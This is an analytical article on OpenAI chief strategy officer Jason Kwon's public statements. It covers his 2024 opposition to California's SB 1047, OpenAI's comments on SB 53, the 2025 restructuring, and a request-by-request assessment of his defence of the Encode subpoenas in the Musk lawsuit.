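# Jason Kwon's X account: OpenAI's chief strategy officer on regulation, restructuring and the 2025 subpoenas

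## Who Jason Kwon is and what his account posts

Jason Kwon is the chief strategy officer of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. He runs the departments that deal with lawmakers and courts, and he has used his X account, @jasonkwon, to answer OpenAI's critics himself. He is best known for two threads in October 2025 that defended OpenAI's subpoenas for documents from nonprofits critical of it.

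### Career and office

Kwon worked as a software engineer and product manager before taking a law degree at UC Berkeley and becoming an associate at the law firm Goodwin. He then worked as an in-house lawyer, first as assistant general counsel at the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and then as general counsel, or top lawyer, of Y Combinator Continuity, an investment arm of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was working at Y Combinator when he helped to found OpenAI. Stanford Law School's *Jason Kwon*, a speaker's biography from 2026, lists Kwon's jobs up to this point without dates. It omits his next job, as OpenAI's general counsel, which he held before becoming chief strategy officer.

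According to the same biography, he now oversees the company's policy, legal, risk, social impact research, people (hiring and personnel) and international work, an unusually broad role. In 2025, OpenAI's critics accused it of using a lawsuit to put pressure on groups working on AI legislation. If Kwon had the same role then, he oversaw both the lawyers who sent the subpoenas and the staff who negotiated over the legislation. He would therefore have been the natural person to answer the critics, but would also have had a stake in the answer.

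The policy side of Kwon's office grew in 2026. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reported on 19 June that Dean Ball would join OpenAI on 6 July to lead a new team called Strategic Futures and report to Kwon. Ball had been a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. His team's brief covers the risks of the most advanced AI, its effects on jobs, and the relations between AI laboratories, governments and society.

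In November 2026 OpenAI hired Jill Hazelbaker, then president and chief corporate affairs officer of Uber, for a job close to Kwon's. She starts in early December as chief corporate affairs officer, running global communications and reporting to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*. She takes over from Hannah Wong, the chief communications officer, who left in January. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, led the communications team in the interim.

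None of that was on Kwon's list of duties. The two roles may overlap slightly. *OpenAI taps former Uber executive Jill Hazelbaker to lead corporate affairs* (Hsiao, 2026) described the new post as shaping how OpenAI engages the public and the institutions that influence AI's future, and Kwon's policy staff presumably deal with some of those institutions. But Forlini reported no transfer of policy or legal work to Hazelbaker and no change to Kwon's title. This suggests that he is still chief strategy officer in December 2026 with the same remit, though no dated report has given him the title since Dina's article in June.

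### When a post counts as a company statement

An executive can post personal views as well as company policy. Readers of Kwon's posts about the subpoenas, the legal demands that OpenAI sent to its critics, therefore need to know whether he is giving OpenAI's explanation or only his own.

OpenAI adopted one of Kwon's posts as its own statement when it sent a reporter to it instead of issuing a separate one. On 10 October 2025, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of a small AI policy nonprofit called Encode, accused OpenAI on X of intimidating its critics. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI referred Fortune to a post Kwon had written that day. Kwon's wording fits this reading, since he wrote that "we wanted to know" whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors, and "we" can only mean the company.

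Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also posted on X about the same accusation. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Achiam was senior too, but he disclaimed any authority to speak for OpenAI, while the company pointed the press to Kwon.

Lehane's case is less clear. He had written on LinkedIn that OpenAI "worked to improve" SB 53, California's 2025 AI transparency law. Calvin took this as the company's account of its own lobbying and cited it as one of his reasons for going public. His reading was fair, since Lehane was head of global affairs and was writing about a matter within his job, but Goldman did not report that OpenAI had directed anyone to the post.

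The October referral covers only one post. It is good evidence that OpenAI stood behind Kwon's explanation of the Encode subpoenas, but weaker evidence that it stood behind his other posts, even those on related subjects. It has no bearing on whether the explanation was true. Kwon was not under oath when he gave it, and opposing lawyers had no chance to question him about it.

### Musk's lawsuit

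OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of a federal case that Elon Musk brought against it in August 2024, after an earlier suit in a California state court. They were part of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side gathers evidence from the other and from outsiders. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and it can go to people who are not parties to the case. Each request for production is a numbered item in a subpoena that names a category of documents to hand over. Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees, came to OpenAI's attention because it had filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. An amicus brief is a filing in which a non-party offers the court an argument on a question in the case.

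Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its early years. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI and Altman replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have sole control of the company.

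OpenAI (2025) then filed counterclaims against Musk and his AI company, xAI, on 9 April 2025. It alleged that in 2017, when the founders were planning a for-profit company, Musk demanded a majority stake, control of the board and the post of chief executive. When they refused, he proposed that his car company, Tesla, absorb OpenAI. They refused that too, and he left the board in February 2018. OpenAI alleged that after ChatGPT succeeded without him, he began a campaign to bring the company down through attacks in the press and on X, a demand for corporate records made on a pretext, "harassing legal claims" and a "sham bid" for OpenAI's assets. It asked the court to order Musk to stop and to hold him responsible for the damage.

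That list does not include money for outside critics. This matters for the subpoenas because discovery has to concern something at issue in the lawsuit. An alleged campaign of harassment is broad enough that a lawyer could argue for asking who was paying OpenAI's opponents, but OpenAI had to make that argument and did not do so in its opening summary of the campaign.

On 12 August 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss OpenAI's harassment counterclaims against Musk, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court* (2025). Her ruling let OpenAI pursue the claims but did not find that any harassment had taken place.

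The court also limited OpenAI's discovery. By the end of that month, a magistrate judge, who handles procedural disputes for the trial judge, had blocked further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI for the time being, according to the case history in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. The order also covered any part that Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had played in the offer. The offer was the "sham bid" on OpenAI's own list and a central part of its counterclaims. Encode and Calvin received their subpoenas that same month.

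Musk used subpoenas against outsiders too. In October 2025 the court let him serve one by Federal Express on a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, after process servers and investigators had failed 11 times to hand it to her in person. This supports Kwon's general point, in his post of 10 October, that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. But the comparison is limited, because her former job made her an obvious witness to how OpenAI was governed, unlike Encode.

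That post is also the clearest example of Kwon writing about the case. He justified asking who was behind Encode by pointing to its decision to support Musk in court and to funding that he said it had not "fully disclosed".

In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw out Musk's fraud claims, having said at a hearing that there was "plenty of evidence" for a jury to consider. Miami Herald's *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* reported that Musk dropped them on the eve of the trial in April, leaving two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint. These were breach of charitable trust, roughly the misuse of assets given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, the claim that Altman and Brockman had profited unfairly from the change. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

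After three weeks of trial in Oakland, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours. On 18 May 2026 they found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, known as the statute of limitations. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed both claims. The dates may have been awkward for Musk because, according to OpenAI's counterclaims, he knew in advance about the for-profit subsidiary that it announced in March 2019, turned down shares in it, and raised no objection.

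Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The appeal may be hard to win because when he sued and what he knew beforehand are questions of fact, and the judge said so much evidence supported the jury's verdict that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot" (Fortune, 2026).

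The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust", a claim he believed he would have won. At the trial he had compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. Having lost, Molo had an interest in reading the verdict narrowly, but he was right about its scope. Kwon cannot cite it as a ruling that OpenAI kept to its mission, nor can Encode cite it as a ruling on the arguments in its amicus brief. AP's report of the judgment covers only Musk's claims and does not mention a decision on OpenAI's charge that Musk had been harassing it.

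## What Kwon has said on AI regulation and on OpenAI's restructuring

Kwon gave his fullest views on AI regulation in an August 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. In October 2025 he wrote on X that OpenAI had not opposed a later bill, SB 53, a claim that is true only in a narrow sense. He argued for OpenAI's restructuring, its change of corporate form, at a company event that month and mentioned it only briefly in his October threads.

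### The letter against SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to publish a safety plan and protected employees who reported dangerous models to California's attorney general. A company that misled the public about safety could have faced penalties if harm followed.

Kwon wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August 2024, under the heading "OPPOSE". In the letter, OpenAI (2024), he mainly argued that the federal government should write the rules for the most advanced models. The bill dealt with dangers such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which he thought federal security agencies were best placed to handle. He said state oversight bodies would compete with the federal government for the few people who understood the risks, and warned that a "patchwork of state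 laws" would hold back innovation and weaken the American lead over China.

His other argument, about California's economy, was that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". He gave no example or estimate, and instead quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, who had warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state.

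Kwon listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported. One backed the new US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to AI tools for research, and the third funded AI education. As he described them, none imposed safety duties on developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, complained in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* that Kwon had spent four pages objecting only that the bill came from a state. Kwon did not say which provisions he would change, or whether OpenAI would support the same bill in Congress. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher and safety campaigner, asked him to list the rules he wanted to bind OpenAI and its competitors. Mowshowitz quoted the question but no reply from Kwon.

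Mowshowitz also accused OpenAI of inconsistency because it supported AB 3211, a California bill on labelling AI-generated content. The accusation is partly unfair, since Kwon had written that states could regulate deepfakes. But AB 3211 would also have affected companies far outside California. Kwon's worry about a patchwork of state laws applied to both bills, so only his national security argument gave a reason to treat them differently.

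Two former OpenAI employees answered Kwon's letter the next day. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told Newsom and the legislature's leaders that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely. They argued that California could not wait for Congress, which had shown no willingness to pass meaningful AI rules and could override the state's law if it ever did. They also said OpenAI had already promised most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The bill would have made the company show the public that it was keeping those promises.

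They called the fear of an exodus "contrived". The bill covered anyone doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters. That is a good answer to the warning about relocation, but not to Lofgren's point that companies might withhold models from Californians. In October 2025, a month after SB 53 became law, OpenAI pledged to stay in the state, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. But SB 53 was a lighter law than SB 1047 would have been.

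In 2024, a spokesperson told Business Insider that OpenAI strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position" and directed the outlet to Kwon's letter. OpenAI used Kwon's words as its official answer again a year later, when it sent Fortune to his post.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Wiener objected to the loss of oversight, whereas Kwon's letter had been about which government should provide it.

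### Staff who disagreed

In October 2025 Kwon cited the SB 1047 debate as evidence that OpenAI lets its staff disagree. He wrote that they were "free to express their takes on regulation", even against the company's position. Mowshowitz reproduced the thread on his blog, thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, with hostile comments between Kwon's paragraphs. Kwon also shared an earlier post about SB 1047. Mowshowitz described it, without quoting it, as OpenAI telling employees they could sign a petition for the bill.

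About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported California's AI bill in a signed statement, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). That total combines four companies and includes former employees, so it does not show how many OpenAI staff felt free to sign.

Freedom to disagree about a bill is also narrower than freedom to criticize the company. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had made departing employees sign away the right to criticize it or lose equity worth millions of dollars. Achiam wrote in October 2025 that the company had recognized this as a mistake and corrected it, yet in the same thread he said he might be risking his career by criticizing the subpoenas. His worry was about criticizing legal tactics rather than a bill, so it does not contradict Kwon, but it suggests the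 freedom Kwon described had limits.

### Whether OpenAI opposed SB 53

SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's next attempt at an AI safety law. It drew on recommendations from experts Newsom had convened, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by Wiener's office. OpenAI's position on SB 53 became an issue in the subpoena dispute because the company had asked Encode for its documents about the bill.

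Kwon denied that the subpoena had anything to do with opposition to regulation. "We did not oppose SB53; we provided comments for harmonization with other standards," he wrote, in the text thezvi reproduced. He added that OpenAI was among the first companies to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and one of the few that let US and British government institutes test their models. In his second thread he repeated that OpenAI had not opposed SB53.

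Whether he was right depends on what counts as opposing. A company can formally oppose a bill, as OpenAI did with SB 1047. It can also accept a bill's purpose but ask for changes, as Anthropic did with SB 1047. Anthropic offered its support if Wiener amended the bill, got many of its changes, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. A company can also ask for a change that would leave the law in place but remove most of its effect.

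The main evidence is a letter that Lehane sent to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf on 11 August 2025, while legislators were still debating SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat developers of the most advanced models as "compliant with its state requirements" once they had either signed a parallel framework such as the EU code or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could more easily bear. He did not name SB 53 or ask for a veto.

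To see what this would have meant, take a developer that has a federal testing agreement and is about to release a new model. Under SB 53 as Newsom signed it, Goldman reported, the company must:

- publish a framework for managing the risks of its models;
- publish a transparency report when it releases a model or substantially changes one;
- report critical safety incidents to the state;
- share its assessments of catastrophic risks.

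Under Lehane's proposal, the federal agreement alone would have satisfied all four duties. The company could have published nothing and not told California about a serious incident without breaking the state's law. The federal agreement would not have replaced those duties, since Lehane described it as a commitment to evaluations of capabilities relevant to national security and mentioned no duty to publish or to report incidents. It was also voluntary, so a developer could leave it.

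A developer that signed the EU code would have kept more obligations, since Lehane wrote that the code's requirements were "similar to many being contemplated in California". But it would have owed them to European regulators. The code also calls for publishing safety documents only when necessary for certain purposes, whereas SB 53 requires publication outright. Under Lehane's proposal, a company only had to sign the code, not comply with it.

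The effect on SB 53's whistleblower protections is less certain. Lehane asked for an exemption from California's requirements without listing any exceptions, so his request would seem to cover these protections. But his letter was about model safety rules, and legislators acting on it might have left employees' rights alone.

Calvin, who had worked on SB 53, wrote on X that OpenAI had tried to "gut the bill by waiving all the requirements" for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. He told Goldman, more cautiously, that the change could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key requirements. The second claim is easier to defend, because Lehane's proposal required a safety agreement with a federal agency, not just any evaluation work. But OpenAI already had such an agreement, so it would have qualified immediately.

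OpenAI presented its proposal as a way to avoid duplication. Lehane argued that national bodies could run tests that a state could not, especially those that needed sensitive information or national security expertise. After Newsom signed the bill, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn, in a passage thezvi quoted, that the law as passed made it easier to align state rules with federal ones. Harmonization is a fair word for the part of the proposal about the EU code, which contained comparable duties, but a poor one for the federal part, which would have replaced duties to the public and the state with a voluntary testing agreement.

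Kwon may still have been right about OpenAI's formal position on SB 53. Calvin had every reason to mention any registered opposition but cited the letter instead, which suggests that OpenAI never registered any. Only the legislature's list of positions could settle this. Even so, Kwon's description of OpenAI's comments was misleading, because the company had asked for a change that would have let it avoid most of the law's requirements.

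### OpenAI's position in 2026

OpenAI later became more willing to support state laws. In September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and said OpenAI would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted. The company still preferred federal rules, as Kwon had in 2024, but no longer treated that preference as a reason for states not to legislate. Saunders and Kokotajlo had similarly argued against waiting for Congress.

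Lehane made this statement, and any posts Kwon wrote about policy in 2026 drew little attention. Ball, Kwon's new head of Strategic Futures, argued against SB 1047 on a 2024 podcast on which Calvin argued for it. Ball's team works on subjects including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, according to his announcement, *That Untravell'd World*, in Hyperdimensional.

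### The restructuring

Since 2019, OpenAI had been a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. The company capped investors' returns, and any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have lost control of the business and become a separate charity working on health care, education and science.

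Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun a review that October, after news of the planned conversion. Her office represents the public interest in Delaware nonprofits such as OpenAI. In May 2025, after pressure from Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October, when both attorneys general agreed, with conditions, not to object. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists Jennings's conditions.

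Critics of the plan compared the results in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The main differences were:

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints directors and can block unsafe releases |
| Mission takes priority over profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
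| Nonprofit's share of the company | About 2% | Roughly 9–19%, from a reported $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Nonprofit's right to profits above the caps | Yes | No | No |

### Kwon's case for it

In his October threads, Kwon mentioned the restructuring only to say that Musk and several nonprofits had opposed it. He gave his reasons for it at the OpenAI Forum, the company's discussion program, where he appeared with Achiam the week the restructuring was completed.

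In OpenAI's account of the event, Kwon said that the biggest bottleneck in advancing AI was access to compute, the chips and data centers that train and run models. These cost enormous sums, and a public benefit corporation could raise the money more easily. He said this could decide whether OpenAI was "driving a lot of this technological change" or just one of several companies doing so. He also recalled asking a research executive, Bob McGrew, what was coming next and being told, "It's research." Kwon took this to mean that a company must be ready to change course when the science does.

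Some evidence supports Kwon's point about money. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that OpenAI had told Bonta that many potential investors declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role. SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion investment once the new structure was settled. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told the news site CalMatters that the old structure had made it hard to raise capital and pay employees in shares.

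But investors may prefer a new structure without needing it. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times the original investment did little to limit fundraising. Obsolete also reported that OpenAI had struck deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in the year before the change. These deals do not prove that the old structure would have been enough, because some partners may have expected the restructuring when they signed.

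### Profit caps and control

The caps mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful. In May 2025, Altman defended removing them by saying that they had made sense for a world with one dominant AI company, but that there were now many. This is hard to reconcile with Kwon's argument, because Kwon wanted the money so that OpenAI could lead the others. The public would lose more by giving up the caps the further ahead OpenAI got.

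Obsolete illustrated the loss with estimates, based on work by the economist Anton Korinek, that a successful OpenAI would be worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, most of that would have gone to the nonprofit. A 26% share would be worth about $8 trillion, not counting any extra shares. But OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion at the time of the deal, and at that valuation the nonprofit's $130 billion stake was far larger than its old 2%.

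The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also has a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or the full details of the old profit caps, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the exchange was fair. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the 15-year deadline would give the foundation a reason to favor speed over caution.

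The attorneys general did more to protect the foundation's control than its claim to future profits. Jennings secured the foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors, who may consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can block a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also notify Jennings before making significant changes to its governance.

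Nonprofit control is weaker in practice than these powers suggest. At the time of the deal, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the company they were supervising. The agreement required only that there be two directors within a year who did not sit on both boards. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, part of a coalition that had opposed the plan, told CalMatters in the article LAist republished that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

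Even so, Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. One of the group's remaining objections directly concerns Kwon's office. The rule requiring directors to put the mission before profit does not explicitly cover lobbying, so they may weigh shareholders' interests when OpenAI decides which AI laws to support or resist.

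## The defence of the Encode subpoenas, claim by claim

Kwon's defence justifies the questions about Musk, which OpenAI had a plausible legal reason to ask, but not the demands for Encode's documents on SB 53 and OpenAI's governance, because OpenAI did not limit those demands to Musk.

### From the brief to the reply

Encode is a youth-led group that says it has more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. On 27 December 2024, its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) asked the court hearing Musk's lawsuit for permission to submit a brief supporting part of his request for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. Encode backed only the part that would have stopped OpenAI's restructuring. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI did not.

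Encode argued that the restructuring would harm the public, partly by removing two safeguards. One was OpenAI's promise that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The other was the nonprofit board's power to cancel all equity in the company if safety required it, which Altman had described in a 2022 text message.

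Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction in March 2025 but was willing to hold a trial (O'Brien, 2025, *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*). She had therefore decided the motion Encode wrote about roughly five months before OpenAI sent its subpoenas. OpenAI sent two in early August, the first to Encode and the second to Calvin personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*).

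The San Francisco Standard covered the subpoenas in September, but Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 before posting his full account in a thread on 10 October. He told Goldman he had not wanted a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill. He wrote that OpenAI might have been acting in good faith if it had only sent a subpoena to Encode's office about its funders and any contact with Musk. He objected that it had also sent a sheriff's deputy to his home and demanded his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

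Kwon replied the same day that there was "quite a lot more to the story". thezvi reproduced his reply in full, including the list of documents OpenAI had requested.

### Encode's motives and money

Kwon first argued that Encode had invited questions because it "quickly filed in support of Musk" without fully disclosing its funding. He also found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, had already accused the company's nonprofit critics of trying to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funders, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. She wanted to know whether those funders held stakes in OpenAI's competitors.

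Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, replied that the company only had to read the brief to learn who was funding Encode's part in the Musk case. He was right about the brief itself, in which Encode stated that nobody except Encode or its lawyers had contributed money intended to pay for it, and that no party's lawyer had written any of it. But the statement did not list Encode's donors, and a competitor could have given Encode money for its general work without making the statement false. Kwon was also asking who had paid for Encode's work on SB 53, which the brief did not cover.

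Still, most groups have donors whom their opponents cannot name, so Kwon needed a reason to suspect Musk in particular. The speed of Encode's filing was a weak reason. OpenAI had announced its restructuring plan on 26 December, and Encode filed a brief citing the announcement the next day.

Encode's decision to side with Musk was no more suspicious. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI safety researcher, called Kwon's reasoning "ridiculous" because, he said, most of the AI safety community doubted the restructuring. He cited no survey and said he did not know the specifics of the case. But when Encode (2024) announced the brief, it published statements against the restructuring from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Encode had co-sponsored SB 1047, so it did not need Musk's money to agree with them.

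Calvin wrote that Musk did not fund Encode and that they had never spoken to him. Kwon offered no document or witness to the contrary. He said OpenAI was "still curious" whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI".

That question went beyond the lawsuit. If another competitor had been paying Encode, the news would have embarrassed Encode but had no obvious bearing on Musk's claims or OpenAI's claims against him. Page pointed out that nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics.

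### Whether such subpoenas are routine

Kwon called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation". He wrote that when a third party "inserts themselves into active litigation", it becomes subject to standard legal processes.

Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs subpoenas in federal civil cases. A lawyer can issue one without a judge's approval, but can demand only material that is relevant to a claim or defense and worth the effort of producing it. Relevance is a loose test, since a document doesn't have to prove anything by itself. The lawyer must also take reasonable steps to spare the recipient undue burden or expense.

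A recipient who thinks a subpoena for documents goes too far can object in writing, usually within 14 days. They then do not have to hand over the disputed documents unless a judge grants the other side's request to order it. They can also ask the judge to quash, or cancel, the subpoena. Judges have broad discretion over both kinds of request, as a federal court explained in *Order on Motion to Quash* (2026).

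Filing an amicus brief does not change this, because Encode remained a non-party. It brought no claim, faced none, and stood to win or lose nothing in the judgment. OpenAI could have subpoenaed it whether or not it had filed anything. The issue was whether Encode was likely to have relevant documents, and the brief was poor evidence that it did, because it contained an argument about the public interest, not testimony about Musk.

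Kwon also wrote that subpoenas "don't assign fault or carry penalties". They don't assign fault, but a court can hold someone in contempt for ignoring one without an adequate excuse, so a small organization has to find a lawyer and respond. Encode found a lawyer who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

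Page called it "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena a nonprofit for filing an amicus brief. He noted that Delaware's attorney general had filed one in the same case and joked that her subpoena must be on its way. The journalist Timothy Lee wrote that he had covered such cases for 20 years and had "never heard of a company behaving like this". He called OpenAI's tactics "scorched-earth", a description the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought "extremely hyperbolic".

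Page had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups on a letter against the restructuring, so he was not a neutral witness. Lee had no such tie, but he was reporting his own experience and had not searched systematically. Even so, Kwon did not answer them with an example of another company doing the same thing. He was right that subpoenas to non-parties are common, but he gave no evidence that companies often send subpoenas like these.

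Lee also suggested a more innocent explanation, that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon could have said that the lawyers had gone too far, but he defended what they had done.

Page conceded that, because OpenAI had accused Musk of harassing it, the company had a legal right to relevant information from third parties, provided that its requests were well-founded and narrowly tailored. But James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the case.

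Page's view is more convincing, because OpenAI's harassment claims were still before the court and secret payments to its critics would have fitted them. But this would justify asking Encode about Musk, not about everything else it was doing.

### What the nine requests covered

Kwon published all nine requests for production so that people could "judge for themselves what this was really focused on". The list probably comes from Calvin's personal subpoena, because OpenAI's lawyers wrote "You or ENCODE" in it, as if the recipient and Encode were separate.

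| Request | What OpenAI asked for | Whose involvement it had to concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on the founding of Encode | Musk |
| 2 | Documents on coordination over Encode's advocacy, lobbying or public statements about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute |
| 3 | Messages about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute |
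| 4 | Documents on gifts, grants, loans or investments | Musk |
| 5 | Enough documents to show every funder, with amounts and dates | Anyone |
| 6 | All documents on OpenAI's governance and any change to it | Anyone |
| 7 | All documents on SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | Anyone |
| 8 | Documents on an open letter asking OpenAI for transparency | Musk |
| 9 | All documents on the February 2025 bid for OpenAI, or any other bid | Anyone |

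In these requests, "Musk" includes his companies and people acting for him. The Future of Life Institute is an AI safety nonprofit whose president is Max Tegmark.

By a simple count, Kwon was right about the focus. Five of the nine requests concerned ties to Musk, and two of those also covered Meta, Zuckerberg and the institute. Request 9 was also connected to Musk because he had made the February bid. The bid helps explain why the requests covered Meta. OpenAI told the court in August that Musk had approached Zuckerberg about joining it, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent (Fortune, 2025).

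However, OpenAI had better sources for documents about the $97.4 billion takeover bid. Musk's lawyers said he and xAI had already handed over their documents, according to NDTV. Nothing in Kwon's thread suggested that Encode, a three-person policy group, had been involved in the bid.

The count also does not show how much each request would have produced. If Calvin was telling the truth and Encode had no ties to Musk, requests 1, 4 and 8 would have produced nothing, and requests 2 and 3 would have produced at most some correspondence with Meta or the Future of Life Institute. Nearly everything Encode had to hand over would have come from requests 5, 6 and 7, which did not depend on Musk. Kwon wrote that if Encode had no relevant information, it could "simply respond that way", but Encode could not have said that about its own funders or work on SB 53.

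Request 5 had some connection to the case, since a full list of funders would have shown whether Musk was among them. But request 4 already covered his direct and indirect contributions. The extra names in request 5 would have helped only if OpenAI did not trust Encode's answer to request 4 or wanted to know about other donors.

The connection is even weaker for request 6. OpenAI's restructuring was central to Musk's lawsuit, but Encode's opinions about it could not show what OpenAI's founders had promised Musk, and OpenAI had its own governance records.

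Request 7 was the hardest to defend. Legislators were still debating SB 53 when OpenAI asked for the documents, and Encode was one of the groups working to pass the bill. Its files could have shown OpenAI whom it was talking to and what its strategy was. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that some of the messages involved former OpenAI employees, and that the bill was meant to protect whistleblowers.

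Encode might also have had a constitutional objection. Mowshowitz argued on thezvi that several of the requests violated the First Amendment, which gives political groups some protection from having to reveal their members, donors and internal discussions. He cited *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, in which the Ninth Circuit shielded a ballot campaign's internal strategy messages from discovery, and *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, in which the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for the names of charities' major donors. *Perry* would apply better to Encode's internal planning on SB 53 than to its messages to legislators, because legislators were outsiders. No judge ruled on the First Amendment objection.

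Kwon addressed request 7 in a second thread later that month. He wrote that asking for "all" documents was "standard language" and that the lawyers on each side then narrow the request by negotiating, objecting and refusing. He added that critics who focused on one word were ignoring "the other hundreds" that made OpenAI's real concern clear.

Kwon was right that lawyers often ask for too much at first, because they do not know what the other side has and expect to settle for less. But the problem with request 7 was its subject, not the word "all". Request 8 also asked for "all" documents, but only those about Musk's involvement in the open letter. OpenAI's lawyers could have limited request 7 in the same way. Instead, they asked for everything about SB 53, "including" anything that involved Musk, so the request also covered documents that had nothing to do with him.

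Request 2 already covered any coordination with Musk on lobbying about OpenAI, so most of what request 7 added was unrelated to him. The narrowing Kwon described also did not happen. Calvin said that Encode objected and OpenAI never replied.

### The visit to Calvin's home

Calvin wrote that he and his wife were sitting down to dinner on a Tuesday night when the deputy knocked. He told Field he was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night.

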